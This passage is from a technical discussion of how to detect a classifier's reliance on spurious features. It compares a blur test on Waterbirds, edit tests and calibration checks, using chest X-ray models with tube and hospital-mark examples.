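A simpler test is to blur the whole image. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds, blurred every training image and flagged those whose predicted label changed. The test flagged 70% of the birds on an unusual background and only 6% of the others. Kumar explains this by saying that the network classifies most images by their background and memorizes the exceptions, and that blurring destroys the details it has memorized.

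Retraining with more weight on the flagged images raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true groups instead raised it to 85.8%. The result comes from one dataset and one training run.

The blur test detects reliance on the background only indirectly. Blurring changes both the bird and the background, so a changed label doesn't show which feature was responsible. Blurring also removes the bird's fine detail but keeps the background's colour, so a network that used the bird in sharp images and the background only in blurred ones could produce the same results. The higher accuracy after retraining suggests that the network relies less on backgrounds, but swapping the backgrounds would test this directly.

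### Edit tests and calibration checks

| Method | What it detects | Needs a named feature? | Needs environment labels? | Covers unknown features? | Conclusion about unseen environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration check | A possible consequence of reliance | No | Yes | Yes, without identifying them | Holds for mixtures of tested environments, and more widely under the linear theorem |
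| Edit test | Reliance | Yes | No | No | Holds if only the edited feature's use differs |
| Detect | Reliance | No | No | Those its generator can vary | None without further assumptions |
| Smallest change that alters the answer | Reliance | No | No | Those a person can recognize | None without further assumptions |
| SpRAy | Where the model looks | No | No | Those that form clear clusters | None |
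| Sensitivity ratio | Differences in a feature's influence | No, but needs separate input features | Yes | Only among those inputs | Only under its assumptions |
| Blur test | A consequence of reliance | No | No | Yes, without identifying them | None |

If a model passes the edit test, meaning that changing the mark never changes its score, the score depends only on the rest of the image. The model's accuracy and calibration then carry over to a new hospital that differs only in how it marks patients, however misleading the marks are, because the rest of the image has the same relation to illness as before. A calibration check can't guarantee this for non-linear models. However, the edit test can't detect problems caused by a new scanner or a different mix of patients, whereas a calibration check can reveal problems from any source if they occur in the hospitals tested.

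### When the two checks disagree

The chest-tube model passes the calibration check on the wards of both hospitals but fails an edit test. Editing the tube out of an X-ray of a collapsed lung lowers the model's score from 0.82 to 0.02.

Doctors on those wards can treat the score as a probability as long as tube use stays the same. They should not use the model to find untreated collapsed lungs. The edit test alone would not justify dropping the tube as a feature, because the tube is informative on those wards.

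The model that uses only signs of disease in the lungs gives the reverse result. Its scores are too high in a hospital where illness is less common than in its training data, but adding or removing marks does not change them.

Doctors at the hospital should not treat the model's scores as probabilities, but retraining the model to ignore marks would not help. The hospital should first adjust the scores for its base rate. If the adjusted scores are calibrated on new patients, doctors can use them. Otherwise, the cause may be an unrecorded risk factor or an unstable feature that nobody has edited yet, such as the image style of a particular scanner.
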